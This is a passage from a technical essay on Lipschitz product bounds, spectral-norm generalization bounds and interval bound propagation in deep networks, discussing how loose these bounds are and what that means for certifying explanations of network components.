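The growth can also change a network's predictions. Soleymani and colleagues add a final linear layer to their network and obtain a classifier whose margin doesn't shrink with depth, yet an exponentially small change to the input still flips its prediction. They suggest that this helps explain why batch-normalized image classifiers are vulnerable to noise. In their experiments, noise on individual pixels harmed a trained 56-layer image classifier much more than equally strong noise that changed only the image's singular values. The result fits their explanation but isn't a direct test of it, since the two kinds of noise also differ in other ways.

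Than concludes that normalization reduces the Lipschitz constant exponentially, which appears to contradict Soleymani and colleagues, but the two results concern different functions. Than assumes that batch normalization divides each neuron's input by a fixed standard deviation estimated from training data, as a trained network normally does, so each input is processed separately. If the standard deviations are well above 1, every normalization layer shrinks distances, and the reductions multiply over the layers. Than measured the variances during training on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images, and found that they rose well above 1 in several layers. Soleymani and colleagues instead take the scale from the batch itself, as happens during training, and the batch can be nearly degenerate.

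With Than's numbers, the product bound is still too large to be usable. For ResNet18, a common image classifier, the weight norms multiply to about 10⁵⁰ and the normalization layers contribute a factor of about 10⁻²⁵, which leaves a bound of about 10²⁵. Part of this reduction also only cancels an increase in the weight norms that doesn't change the network's function. If we multiply the weights before a batch normalization layer by 10, the weight norm becomes ten times larger and the normalization factor ten times smaller, because the standard deviation also goes up tenfold. The network still computes the same function, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

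Language models normally use layer normalization or a close variant, which computes its scale from the activations at each position. The scale still depends on the input after training, so a reduction that holds for every input requires a proof that the variance never gets small. Than's formula for layer normalization uses the smallest variance over all inputs. If any input is allowed, that variance is zero, and the only remaining limit is 1/√ε, from the previous section.

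### Inactive neurons, biases and scaling

Kuang and colleagues trace the looseness of the product bound to several causes besides misalignment. The simplest is a neuron that never activates. Their example has one neuron per layer:

y = ReLU(1000x), z = ReLU(−1000y).

The bound is 1000 × 1000 = 10⁶. But y is never negative, so the input to the last ReLU is never positive, z is always 0, and the true Lipschitz constant is 0. The bound misses this because it uses only the norms, which don't contain information about which values y can take.

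Inactive neurons are an extreme case of something more general. Syed and Hu observe that the product bound holds for any nonlinearity with a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it doesn't use the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Consider

f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x).

The norms of the network's two weight matrices are √13 and √2, so the product bound is about 5.1. If we know only that the slopes of the nonlinearity lie between −1 and 1, the Lipschitz constant could be as large as 3 + 2 = 5. If the slopes lie between 0 and 1, the constant is at most 3, since the subtracted term can no longer add to the slope. If the nonlinearity is ReLU, both neurons switch on at the same point, so f(x) = x for positive x and the constant is 1.

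The true Lipschitz constant also depends on the biases, although the product bound does not. A bias shifts the point where a neuron switches on, which affects whether two neurons are active at the same time. Kuang and colleagues take d neurons that all receive the same number x, each with its own bias, and add up their outputs with alternating signs. With 100 neurons the product bound is 100. If all the biases are equal, the neurons cancel in pairs and the output is always 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the neurons with a negative sign are active between x = −1 and x = 1, and the slope there has size 50. The weights are the same in both cases, so any method that uses only the weights must give a bound of at least 50 in both, even though the true constant is 0 in the first. Kuang and colleagues conclude that such methods can overestimate the constant by a factor proportional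 to the width in every layer, and therefore by an exponential factor in deep networks.

The remaining cause of an overly large bound is the scaling of the weights. Kuang and colleagues prove that the rescaling described by Gonon and colleagues can make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large without changing the network's function. Part of a large bound may therefore come from how training happened to distribute the weights' magnitude between layers, and searching over equivalent versions of the network can remove that part.

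The product bound is exact for a single linear layer together with its nonlinearity, under mild conditions that Kuang and colleagues give. It becomes loose when another linear layer follows the nonlinearity. An exact bound would then require accounting for which neurons can be active together.

### Why the exact constant is out of reach

In any region of inputs where the same neurons stay active, a ReLU network computes a linear function. Its Lipschitz constant on that region is the norm of a single matrix, which is easy to compute. The exact Lipschitz constant of the whole network is the largest of these norms over all patterns of active neurons that some input can produce.

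A ReLU network can have a great many regions. With 200 neurons, it has 2²⁰⁰ ≈ 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Many of these never occur, and Raghu and colleagues proved a limit on how many can. For n layers of width k and m input entries, the limit grows as k^(mn). With two input entries and three layers of width 100, this is about 10¹² (up to a constant factor). For an image with 784 pixels, the limit is much larger than the total number of combinations, so it doesn't help.

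*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard. A large number of regions doesn't prove this, because an algorithm might skip most of them. A short construction shows where the difficulty comes from, starting with the satisfiability problem, which is NP-hard. This problem asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "a or b or not c", is true.

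We can build a network whose inputs are the variables, with 0 for false and 1 for true (a few ReLUs clip any values outside this range). More ReLUs count the true clauses and subtract a penalty for every input that is neither 0 nor 1. If the penalty is large enough, this score reaches the number of clauses only when some assignment makes all of them true. Otherwise it stays at least 1 below. The last neuron subtracts the number of clauses from the score, adds 1/2, and applies ReLU.

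The network's Lipschitz constant is positive if some assignment satisfies the formula; otherwise the last neuron never activates and the constant is 0. Computing the constant would therefore determine whether the formula is satisfiable. So would any estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the constant, because such an estimate is 0 exactly when the constant is 0.

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard in the worst case, but it may be easier for trained networks than for networks built to encode logical puzzles. Kuang and colleagues list several exact algorithms, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. They also note that a local constant is easy to compute in a small enough region around an input. A ReLU network is affine near almost every input, so the local constant there is the norm of a single matrix.

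### Measured gaps

For a large network, researchers can only place the true Lipschitz constant between a lower and an upper estimate. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) describes the usual pair. The lower estimate comes from measuring the network's local stretch at a finite sample of inputs in and around the data distribution. The upper estimate is the product bound.

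The ratio of the product bound to the sampled lower estimate overstates how loose the bound is whenever the sample misses the worst input, though it is often used to measure looseness. The size of the error depends on the network. In the tent map, almost any sampled point has the full slope of ±2³², so the lower estimate is exact. In the network that encodes a logical formula, the sampled slopes will usually be 0 even if a solution exists. Soleymani and colleagues' random nearby pairs similarly show almost no growth in a network whose Lipschitz constant is very large.

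Kuang and colleagues cite earlier papers in which the product bound was too large by factors from about 10² to more than 10²⁰, but they don't specify whether those networks were trained or random. For random ReLU networks with the usual initialization, the ratio of the bound to the typical stretch grows by a factor of about 2.83 per layer, so a ratio of 10²⁰ would take about 45 layers. Trained networks have larger norms than random ones in many layers, and there is no comparable formula for how well their layers align.

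Kuang and colleagues also trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, with three weight matrices and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Its product bound was 26.78. Choosing the best scaling for each neuron reduced this to 21.94, and a method based on semidefinite programming, which takes more computation, gave 17.88. Since 17.88 is also an upper bound, the product bound was at least 1.5 times the true Lipschitz constant. That ratio is small, but the network has only three layers. If the ratio grew at the same rate per layer, it would be about 75 after 32 layers.

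For small networks, there is some evidence that the true Lipschitz constant is close to the lower estimate. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the semidefinite method, reports that the tightest version of its bound nearly equals a simple lower estimate. If so, the gap between the product bound and the lower estimate for those networks is almost entirely due to the product bound being too large. However, the tightest version is impractical for large networks, and Syed and Hu use a formulation with fewer free variables, which generally gives larger bounds.

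The evidence is weaker for large trained networks. "Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks" refines the product bound by partly accounting for alignment between layers, which sometimes makes it up to 8 times smaller. Its bounds for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, were still extremely large, and the paper doesn't establish how close they are to the true constant. Training that penalizes the product bound can make it nearly exact, but most networks that people want to explain were not trained that way.

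## What happened when spectral norms were used to bound generalization?

A generalization bound is an upper limit on a trained network's error rate on new data, computed from the training data and the weights. Testing the network on examples kept out of training is simpler, as Arora, Ge and colleagues acknowledge in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach* (2018). Researchers hope bounds will explain why large networks do well on new data when the labels are real, even though they have more weights than training examples and can memorize randomly assigned labels. The number of weights can't explain this, since a network that memorizes has as many weights as one that learns. The norms of the weight matrices might, and in 2017 two groups proved bounds that depend on the product of the matrices' spectral norms.

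### The theorem

Neyshabur and colleagues proved their bound for the same networks as their perturbation lemma, chains of K ReLU layers without biases. Before training, fix a margin γ and a small probability p. Then, with probability at least 1 − p over the choice of training examples, every setting of the weights satisfies

L₀ ≤ L̂ + C · √( (B² · K² · h · ln(Kh) · P² · S + ln(Km/p)) / (γ² · m) ).

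The symbols mean the following:

- L₀ is the probability that the network misclassifies a new example.
- L̂ is the share of training examples on which the margin is at most γ, which includes all the misclassified ones.
- m is the number of training examples, B the greatest length of an input, and h the largest number of neurons in a layer.
- P is the product of the spectral norms, ‖W₁‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.
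- S is the sum over the layers of the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm.
- C is a constant that doesn't depend on the network or the data.

Each ratio in the sum S is called the stable rank of a matrix. It ranges from 1, for a matrix that responds to only one direction, to h, for a matrix that stretches all directions equally.

B · P is the largest possible length of the score vector, so B · P/γ is the ratio of this limit to the margin. A larger γ makes the second term smaller but also raises L̂, because more training examples fall short of the margin.

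### How much noise the weights tolerate

The proof uses the PAC-Bayesian method, which penalizes a network according to how precisely its weights have to be specified. Before seeing the data, we fix a prior distribution over the weights, here a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ for each weight. After training, we add random noise with the same σ to the trained weights w. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and for these two Gaussians it is

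KL = |w|² / (2σ²),

where |w|² is the sum of all the squared weights. A network that tolerates more noise allows a larger σ and gets a smaller penalty. Neyshabur and colleagues show that if the noise has at least an even chance of moving every score by less than γ/4 on every input, then

L₀ ≤ L̂ + 4 · √( (KL + ln(6m/p)) / (m − 1) ).

The perturbation lemma tells us how large σ can be. We can rescale a ReLU network so that all its matrices have the same norm β without changing its function or the product P = β^K. With probability at least 1/2, the noise in every layer has a spectral norm of at most σ√(2h · ln(4Kh)). Putting this into the lemma and requiring that the scores move by at most γ/4 gives

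σ = γ / (42 · K · B · β^(K−1) · √(h · ln(4Kh))).

(The proof uses an approximate value of β because the prior can't depend on the trained weights, and the 42 includes an allowance for this.) The tolerated noise σ is inversely proportional to the product of K − 1 norms, and σ appears squared in the penalty, so the product enters the theorem squared. The theorem then takes a square root, which makes the limit on the error rate proportional to P, while the number of training examples needed for a given limit is proportional to P².

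In the earlier example with 32 layers of norm 1.5, inputs of length 1 and a margin of 5, the formula gives σ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ if each layer has 1,000 neurons. If the entries of the matrices are random, a typical weight is about 0.024, so the proof allows noise of about one 200-millionth of a typical weight. The bound on the error rate falls below 100% only with about 10²⁵ training examples.

### Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky's version

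Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, derived the same product in a different way. They count how many networks are needed to approximate every network with given norms to a given accuracy. The fewer are needed, the less able a network is to fit the training data by chance. They approximate one layer at a time, so the errors build up by the same recurrence as for an explained network.

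Apart from logarithmic factors, their limit on the difference between L₀ and L̂ is proportional to

(‖X‖ / (γ · m)) · P · ( (a₁/‖W₁‖)^(2/3) + … + (a_K/‖W_K‖)^(2/3) )^(3/2).

Here ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs, and P also includes the Lipschitz constants of the nonlinearities. Each neuron in layer i has a vector of incoming weights, and aᵢ is the sum of the lengths of these vectors. Before computing aᵢ, we may subtract a reference matrix, fixed before training, from the layer's weight matrix. For a residual network, the identity is a sensible reference, because aᵢ is then small when the layer does little more than copy its input. P still uses the norms of the full weight matrices.

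The width and depth now appear explicitly only in the logarithms. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of this bound is always at least as good as theirs, and that the two match when all the neurons in a layer have incoming weight vectors of the same length.

### The size of the bounds on a trained network

Arora and colleagues evaluated several of these bounds on VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, after training it on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. The network classified all the training images and 92.45% of the validation images correctly. The researchers compared how many training examples each bound would require, ignoring depth and logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound, from Bartlett and colleagues, would require about 10¹⁵ examples. With 50,000 images, its upper limit on the error rate is roughly 14 million percent. Counting the weights also gives a vacuous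 bound, but a far smaller one.

We should expect a number of about this size from typical spectral norms. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) report in *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* that trained weight matrices usually have spectral norms of 2 or 3. The usual random initialization gives a norm of about 2, and training doesn't move the weights far from their initial values. For 19 layers, the squared product of the norms is about 3 × 10¹¹ if every norm is 2 and about 10¹⁸ if every norm is 3.

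### How much of the excess comes from the product

Even if products of norms give vacuous generalization bounds, they won't necessarily give vacuous limits on the effect of an unexplained part of a network. The perturbation lemma applies to both problems, but a generalization bound can also be vacuous for other reasons.

We can separate the causes by making the product as favorable as possible. Neyshabur and colleagues consider the case in which B · P/γ is about 1. It can't be much smaller, because the scores would then be too small to have a margin of γ. If every matrix in the example has norm 1 and the margin is 1, it still takes about 10¹⁵ training examples to bring the bound below 100%. The product therefore accounts for about ten of the original 25 orders of magnitude, and the other fifteen come from the number of layers, the width and the penalty for every weight in the network.

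Neyshabur and colleagues also ask when this favorable case improves on counting parameters, which limits the difference between training and test error to about √(K²h²/m), ignoring constants and logarithms. Their bound is smaller only if the Frobenius norms satisfy

‖W‖_F < √(h/K) · ‖W‖,

by a margin that grows with the size of the network. In other words, the stable rank must be well below h/K. They call this requirement fairly mild, but it becomes stricter with depth. With 1,000 neurons and 32 layers, the limit is about 31, while a random square matrix of this width has a stable rank of about 250. Even a network that meets the condition may have a vacuous bound, since counting parameters requires about a billion examples here.

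A bound on an explanation's error doesn't include factors for the number of weights or for noise in all of them. If the explanation is wrong only at the first layer, the remaining 31 layers contribute a factor of 1.5³¹ ≈ 288,000, and an error shorter than about 0.00001 passes the test √2·Δ < margin. This requirement is strict, but much less extreme than needing 10²⁵ training examples. A generalization bound can be useless for a network while the product bound still certifies some explanations of it. With several times as many layers, the product alone would make both useless.

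### Growth with the size of the training set

Test error falls as a network gets more training data, so a bound that explains generalization should fall too. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that the spectral bounds can grow instead. They trained five-layer networks with 1,024 neurons per layer to recognize handwritten digits, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training each network when it classified 99% of its training set with a margin of at least 10, so that networks trained on different amounts of data would be comparable.

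The test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples. The product of the spectral norms grew roughly in proportion to m, so although the bounds of both Neyshabur and Bartlett divide by √m, they still grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With 16 times as much data, the test error would fall to about 30% of its original value, while the bounds would rise by a factor of at least 6.6. The bounds were better in experiments with larger batches, where each update uses more examples.

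All these networks had the same depth, so depth can't explain the growth. The growth also weakens guarantees about error terms. If the product grows 16-fold and the margin stays at 10, the largest error that the product bound can certify shrinks about 16-fold, even though the network makes fewer mistakes. Some of this may reflect a real increase in sensitivity, which these measurements don't separate from looseness in the bound.

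Nagarajan and Kolter attribute much of the problem to uniform convergence, the proof technique behind nearly all of these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and test error for a whole class of networks at once. They give an example in which the technique fails even when the class contains only networks that the training method produces, all with small test error.

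In the example, each input has a short part that determines the label, +1 or −1, and a long part of random noise. A linear classifier takes one training step on m examples. Its weights on the short part are then correct, and its weights on the long part are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by that example's label. The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to this sum, so the classifier labels new examples correctly nearly every time.

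Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example while keeping the labels gives a data set exactly as probable as the original, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform convergence bound has to cover both data sets, so it can't be much below 100%. Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network that separates points on two spheres with radii 1 and 1.1. When they moved every training point to the other sphere and gave it the correct label there, the network misclassified all the moved points, even though its test error was small.

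This failure doesn't apply to an unexplained part of a network, because an argument about an error term concerns one network whose weights are already known. It doesn't have to cover other networks that training could have produced. The argument about reversed noise also doesn't use Lipschitz constants or depth. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) later estimated test error from unlabeled data, with results that the thesis calls remarkably precise.

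### Do the bounds rank networks correctly?

A bound can be far too large and still rank networks in the right order, and the first evidence that spectral norm bounds do so was encouraging. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones, and found that the product of the spectral norms closely followed the gap between test and training error. The product kept growing after the gap leveled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth. Their bound also indicated that handwritten digits are easier than CIFAR-10, and that CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 categories, is about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels.

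Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) ran a much larger test in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same loss, covering every combination of three values each for batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They then ranked the networks by each measure and by the difference between test and training error, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

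| Measure | τ over all networks | τ when only depth varies |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound (similar to Bartlett and colleagues') | −0.537 | −0.908 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.909 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.824 |

A τ of −0.537 means that the spectral bound put about 77% of all pairs of networks in the wrong order. The bound was negatively correlated with generalization for each of the seven hyperparameters. For depth, its correlation was almost identical to that of the number of parameters. Deeper networks had larger bounds but generalized better, so ranking networks of different depths by the bound was almost the same as ranking them by number of layers. Jiang and colleagues also tested components of the bound separately, but the results did not improve.

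The path norm did much better. It is computed from the products of the weights along every path through the network, and unlike the spectral product, it doesn't change when we rescale a neuron. Sharpness measures how small a change to the weights is enough to reduce training accuracy.

The two studies can both be right because Bartlett and colleagues changed the data while keeping the architecture fixed, whereas Jiang and colleagues changed the network and its training while keeping the data fixed. Jiang and colleagues warn that experiments with random labels may not represent ordinary training, so I would give their study more weight on why ordinary networks generalize. But neither study measured how sensitive the networks' outputs are to internal errors. A deeper network could be more sensitive in some directions and still generalize better, so a negative τ doesn't show that the product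 bound is loose.

### Measuring how the network damps noise

Arora and colleagues gave a short alternative proof of Neyshabur's theorem that shows how loose the product of spectral norms is. Suppose we can compress a network into one that has nearly the same scores on the training data and is described by q numbers, each with r possible values. There are only r^q such compressed networks, so any bad one is unlikely to do well on many examples by chance. The compressed network's error rate is therefore at most L̂ plus a term proportional to √(q ln r / m).

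To compress a layer, we can split its matrix into simple components, as Gross and colleagues did with their attention matrix, and drop the small ones. The proof drops every component whose size is below a fraction t of the largest, where

t = γ / (3 · K · B · P).

With this choice, the combined errors from all the layers can't use up the margin, even if every later layer amplifies them by its full norm. The number of components that remain is at most the stable rank divided by t². In the example with 32 layers of norm 1.5, t is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is so small that we can drop almost no components. The limit on the number that remain is then about 7 × 10¹³ times the stable rank, although a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns has at most 1,000 components.

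Trained networks don't amplify typical errors in this way. Arora and colleagues added Gaussian noise with 10% of the input's length to the input of one layer of VGG-19, and found that the relative error shrank rapidly over the later layers. This is partly because random noise spreads over all directions, while activations tend to lie in the directions that the weights stretch most. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a stable rank of 10. It stretches an activation vector along its top direction by the full spectral norm, but it stretches typical noise by only √(10/1000) = 0.1 times as much, so a relative error of 10% becomes 1%.

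They replaced the norms in the bound with measurements of this effect on the training data. The layer cushion μᵢ is the largest number such that, on every training example, the output of layer i's matrix is at least μᵢ times its Frobenius norm times the length of its input. The interlayer cushion μᵢ→ is the corresponding number for the rest of the network after layer i, taking the smallest value over the later layers. A larger cushion means that the layers transmit the activations better relative to noise. The resulting bound for a fully connected network is

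L₀ ≤ L̂ + Õ( √( c² · K² · F² · (1/(μ₁²μ₁→²) + … + 1/(μ_K²μ_K→²)) / (γ² · m) ) ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms, F is the length of the longest score vector on the training data, and c measures how much the ReLUs shrink the activations. F takes the place of B · P. With scores of 12, 7 and 3 and a margin of 5, F²/γ² is about 8, whereas (B · P/γ)² in the example is about 7.4 billion.

The compression method uses randomness to make its errors resemble Gaussian noise. It draws a set of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1 before seeing the data, stores only the weight matrix's correlation with each one, and rebuilds an approximate weight matrix from those correlations.

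For VGG-19, the new bound was orders of magnitude below the earlier ones. Its estimate of the number of parameters that matter was small in the later layers. For layer 12, which has about 2.4 million weights, the estimate was about 22,700. In the earlier layers the estimate could exceed the actual number of weights, as in layer 6, which has about 590,000 weights but an estimate of about 3.5 million. This is far more than the 50,000 training images, so the bound was still vacuous. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing the product, because the new bound replaces the stable ranks as well.

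The bound also only partly tracks generalization. After 120 epochs, the network's training error was almost zero, but its test error kept improving. The bound improved too, but less. An AlexNet trained on true labels had larger layer cushions than one trained on shuffled labels, as the theory predicts.

The improved bound applies to the compressed network, not the original one. Arora and colleagues measured the cushions only on training examples and left open whether the same properties hold on all inputs. The proof also assumes that the later layers behave almost linearly under the noise.

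Later papers tried to prove bounds for the original network. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that if noise-resilience conditions hold on the training data, they also hold on most new data. Their bound covers the original network and avoids the product of spectral norms. But it grows as the smallest input to any ReLU on the training data approaches zero, because a tiny change can then switch the neuron on or off. In practice, some of these inputs are always tiny, so the bound is large. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework that extends the result of Arora and colleagues to the original network.

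These measurements suggest that many errors in an explanation will also shrink before they reach the output, but they don't prove it for any particular error. Arora and colleagues deliberately used random errors, while the error an explanation leaves could lie in exactly the directions that later layers stretch most. A guarantee for the compressed network would likewise concern the explanation, but the safety question is about the original network.

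### Bounds that are not vacuous

According to Jiang and colleagues, Dziugaite and Roy showed in 2017 that optimizing the PAC-Bayesian bound numerically can give a reasonably tight bound. They searched over many noise distributions for one that gives a small bound, instead of deriving the tolerated noise from the norms. Their result holds for a network with random noise in its weights. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2019), Zhou, Veitch and colleagues used the compressed size of networks to bound their generalization error. Their bound covers compressed image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

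Bounds for language models are more recent. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of features active in a model's activations. It measures loss in bits per token, and guessing uniformly among GPT-2 Small's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits.

| Model | Loss on the data | Bound, 32,000 calibration samples | Bound, 200,000 calibration samples | Uniform guessing |
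|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 6.43–6.44 | 15.42 | 13.60 | 17.97 |

The bounds with 200,000 samples are nonvacuous but weak. They rule out a model no better than guessing. However, a loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 29,000, while the measured loss of GPT-2 Small corresponds to about 1 in 165.

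*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of a prompt chosen to make a language model do well on a task. The model's weights are fixed, so the bound only has to account for the choice of prompt. For the roughly 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts mentioned earlier, a standard counting argument limits the difference between the error rate on 1,000 examples and on new data to about 23 percentage points, or a little more for high confidence. With 100 examples, the limit is more than 70 points. The paper reduces the penalty for a large prompt space by using a more informative prior, which gives plausible prompts more weight.

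These four approaches avoid exponential growth by measuring noise directly or by counting something that doesn't compound from layer to layer, instead of multiplying the layers' spectral norms. Research on such bounds continues. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) addresses the rescaling problem that Gonon and colleagues raised. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses surrogates that can be certified, and *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) uses the quality of a network's representations. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that learn from rewards a program can check.

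This way of avoiding the product of norms cannot be used for an unexplained part of a network when the claim must hold on every input. A generalization bound limits only an average over inputs, so even a perfectly tight bound would allow a mechanism that acts on one input in a billion.

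## Why do interval bounds grow in the same way?

Interval bound propagation covers every input in a region without using matrix norms. It computes each neuron's lower and upper limits from those of the previous layer. Unlike the product bound, it uses the biases and can detect neurons that never activate. In deep networks the limits still tend to grow exponentially, often faster than the product bound.

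### Carrying a box through a network

The limits on a layer's neurons describe a box with one side per neuron. For each neuron, let c be the midpoint between its limits and r half the distance between them. A linear layer with matrix W and bias b turns these into

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| is the matrix W without its minus signs. For example, suppose a neuron computes 2x − 3y, and x and y both lie between 0 and 1. The midpoint is 2 · 0.5 − 3 · 0.5 = −0.5 and the half-width is 2 · 0.5 + 3 · 0.5 = 2.5, so the result lies between −3 and 2. Both limits are exact, since x = 0 and y = 1 give −3, and x = 1 and y = 0 give 2.

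ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so we can find the output interval by applying ReLU to the two limits. The limits −3 and 2 become 0 and 2, and the half-width falls from 2.5 to 1. ReLU never increases a half-width.

The network gives the same answer for every input in the region if the lower bound on the final score for the correct class is above the upper bound on every other score. Bounding the differences between scores directly is better, because separate bounds allow for both scores being at their worst at once, even if no single input causes this. Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) note in *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that the whole calculation takes only two forward passes through the network.

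The method can also bound the effect of an explanation's errors. If the error term at a layer can move a neuron by at most d, we add d to that neuron's half-width. The half-widths then follow the same recurrence, with |Wᵢ| in place of the Lipschitz constant Lᵢ.

### The wrapping effect

Suppose a network has two neurons per layer and every layer rotates its input by 45 degrees. The input lies in a square that reaches from −1 to 1 along both axes. After one layer, the square stands on a corner, with its corners √2 from the center. Interval bounds form a box with sides parallel to the axes, so the smallest box around the tilted square has a half-width of √2. The bounds for the next layer are computed by rotating this whole box, including corners that no input reaches, so the half-width grows by another factor of √2.

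Eight layers turn the input by 360 degrees, so the network returns it unchanged. The true half-width is 1, but the interval method gives (√2)⁸ = 16. This overestimation is called the wrapping effect, and Morawiecki and colleagues illustrate it with the same rotation.

The overestimate depends on how many layers the network uses to compute the function. Four layers that each rotate by 90 degrees also return the input unchanged, but their intervals are exact because a square rotated by 90 degrees is still an axis-aligned box. With 360 layers that each rotate by one degree, the half-width ends at about 480. *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again* (Krukowski, Wilczak et al., 2024) notes that the effect is well known from computing guaranteed solutions to differential equations, where smaller time steps also increase the overestimate.

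Krukowski and colleagues worked out the growth for wide layers with random orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths as rotations do. Each row is a random vector of length 1, so its n entries are typically about 1/√n in size, and their absolute values add up to about √(2n/π). If we draw a new box after every layer, the half-width grows by this factor each time. The exact box grows by the factor only once, because the product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal. With 100 neurons per layer the factor is about 8, so a box with a starting half-width of 1 grows to about 10⁹ after 10 layers of interval bounds, while the exact box has a half-width of about 8.

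This theorem covers only linear networks. In a random ReLU network, ReLU also halves the interval widths on average. With the usual initialization and 1,000 neurons per layer, the widths still grow by a factor of about 18 per layer, or about 10⁴⁰ over 32 layers.

### Intervals compared with products of norms

For a linear network, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, write the exact half-widths and the layerwise ones side by side:

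exact: |W_K · … · W₁| r, layerwise: |W_K| · … · |W₁| r.

The layerwise formula takes the absolute value of every matrix entry before multiplying the matrices, so positive and negative contributions can't cancel as they can in the exact formula, which takes absolute values after multiplying.

The same happens with the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). If x lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron ranges from 0 to 3 and the second from 0 to 2, so the interval for f runs from −2 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 1. An output of 3 would require x = 1 in the first neuron and x ≤ 0 in the second.

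A linear layer multiplies the largest half-width by at most the largest row sum of |W|. This row sum is the ∞-norm of W, so interval bounds are never worse than the product of these norms. They can be much better, as in the chain that alternates diag(2, 1/2) and diag(1/2, 2). There the intervals are exact, and each half-width doubles and halves in turn, whereas the norms multiply to 4.3 billion over 32 layers. Interval bounds also establish that Kuang and colleagues' inactive neuron always outputs 0, where the product bound is 10⁶.

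Interval bounds can be tighter or looser than the product of spectral norms. The rotations all have spectral norm 1, so the product bound is exact for them. For the ten random orthogonal layers of width 100, every point of the input box is within √100 = 10 of its center, so the product bound keeps every output within 10 of its midpoint. This is close to the true value of 8, while the interval method gives 10⁹. For the random ReLU network with 32 layers, the product bound is 3 × 10¹⁴, while the intervals grow by a factor of about 10⁴⁰.

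Intervals record each neuron's range but not how the neurons vary together, which the spectral norm of a single matrix partly takes into account. If we know only an error term's length, converting it to intervals loses precision even before the first layer. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* that the smallest box around an n-dimensional ball has corners √n times as far from the center as the ball's surface, or about 32 times as far for 1,000 neurons.

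### When the intervals are exact

Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact half-width divided by the layerwise one. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact, and 0.001 means they are 1,000 times too wide. They call a network propagation invariant if its tightness is 1 for every input box.

Two linear layers are propagation invariant if, for each input and output, the products of the weights along all the paths between them have the same sign. The paths then can't cancel, so taking absolute values in each layer before multiplying doesn't loosen the bounds. Layers without negative weights satisfy this condition but can represent far fewer functions. Negative weights are allowed but heavily restricted. If no weights are zero, the signs at any three corners of a rectangle in the product matrix determine the sign at the fourth. For a 100-by-100 product matrix, we can choose only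 199 of the 10,000 signs freely. Such a network can't compute both x + y and x − y, for example, because three of the four signs are positive, which would force the fourth to be positive too.

Randomly initialized networks are far from this condition. For two linear layers with 500 neurons between them, Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about 0.056. For ten layers of this width, their result limits tightness to about 6 × 10⁻⁷, so the intervals are at least 1.8 million times too wide. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, because it changes the exact and layerwise half-widths by the same factor.

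The exact box is hard to compute for ReLU networks, but tightness can be approximated at individual inputs. The method compares how fast the exact and layerwise boxes grow as a box around the input expands, while that box is still too small for any neuron to switch on or off. On a small digit classifier, the approximation differed from the exact tightness by at most 0.5% for input boxes up to the size used in training, and by 2.2% for boxes twice as large.

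### Training for tight intervals

Interval bounds take little enough computation that we can calculate them at every training step, so we can train a network to make them small. The usual method takes the worst combination of scores that the output box allows and trains the network to classify that correctly. Mao and colleagues compared several versions of this method on a four-layer image classifier for CIFAR-10. They allowed every color value in an image, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by up to 2 or 8. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier proves that the answer stays correct under all such changes.

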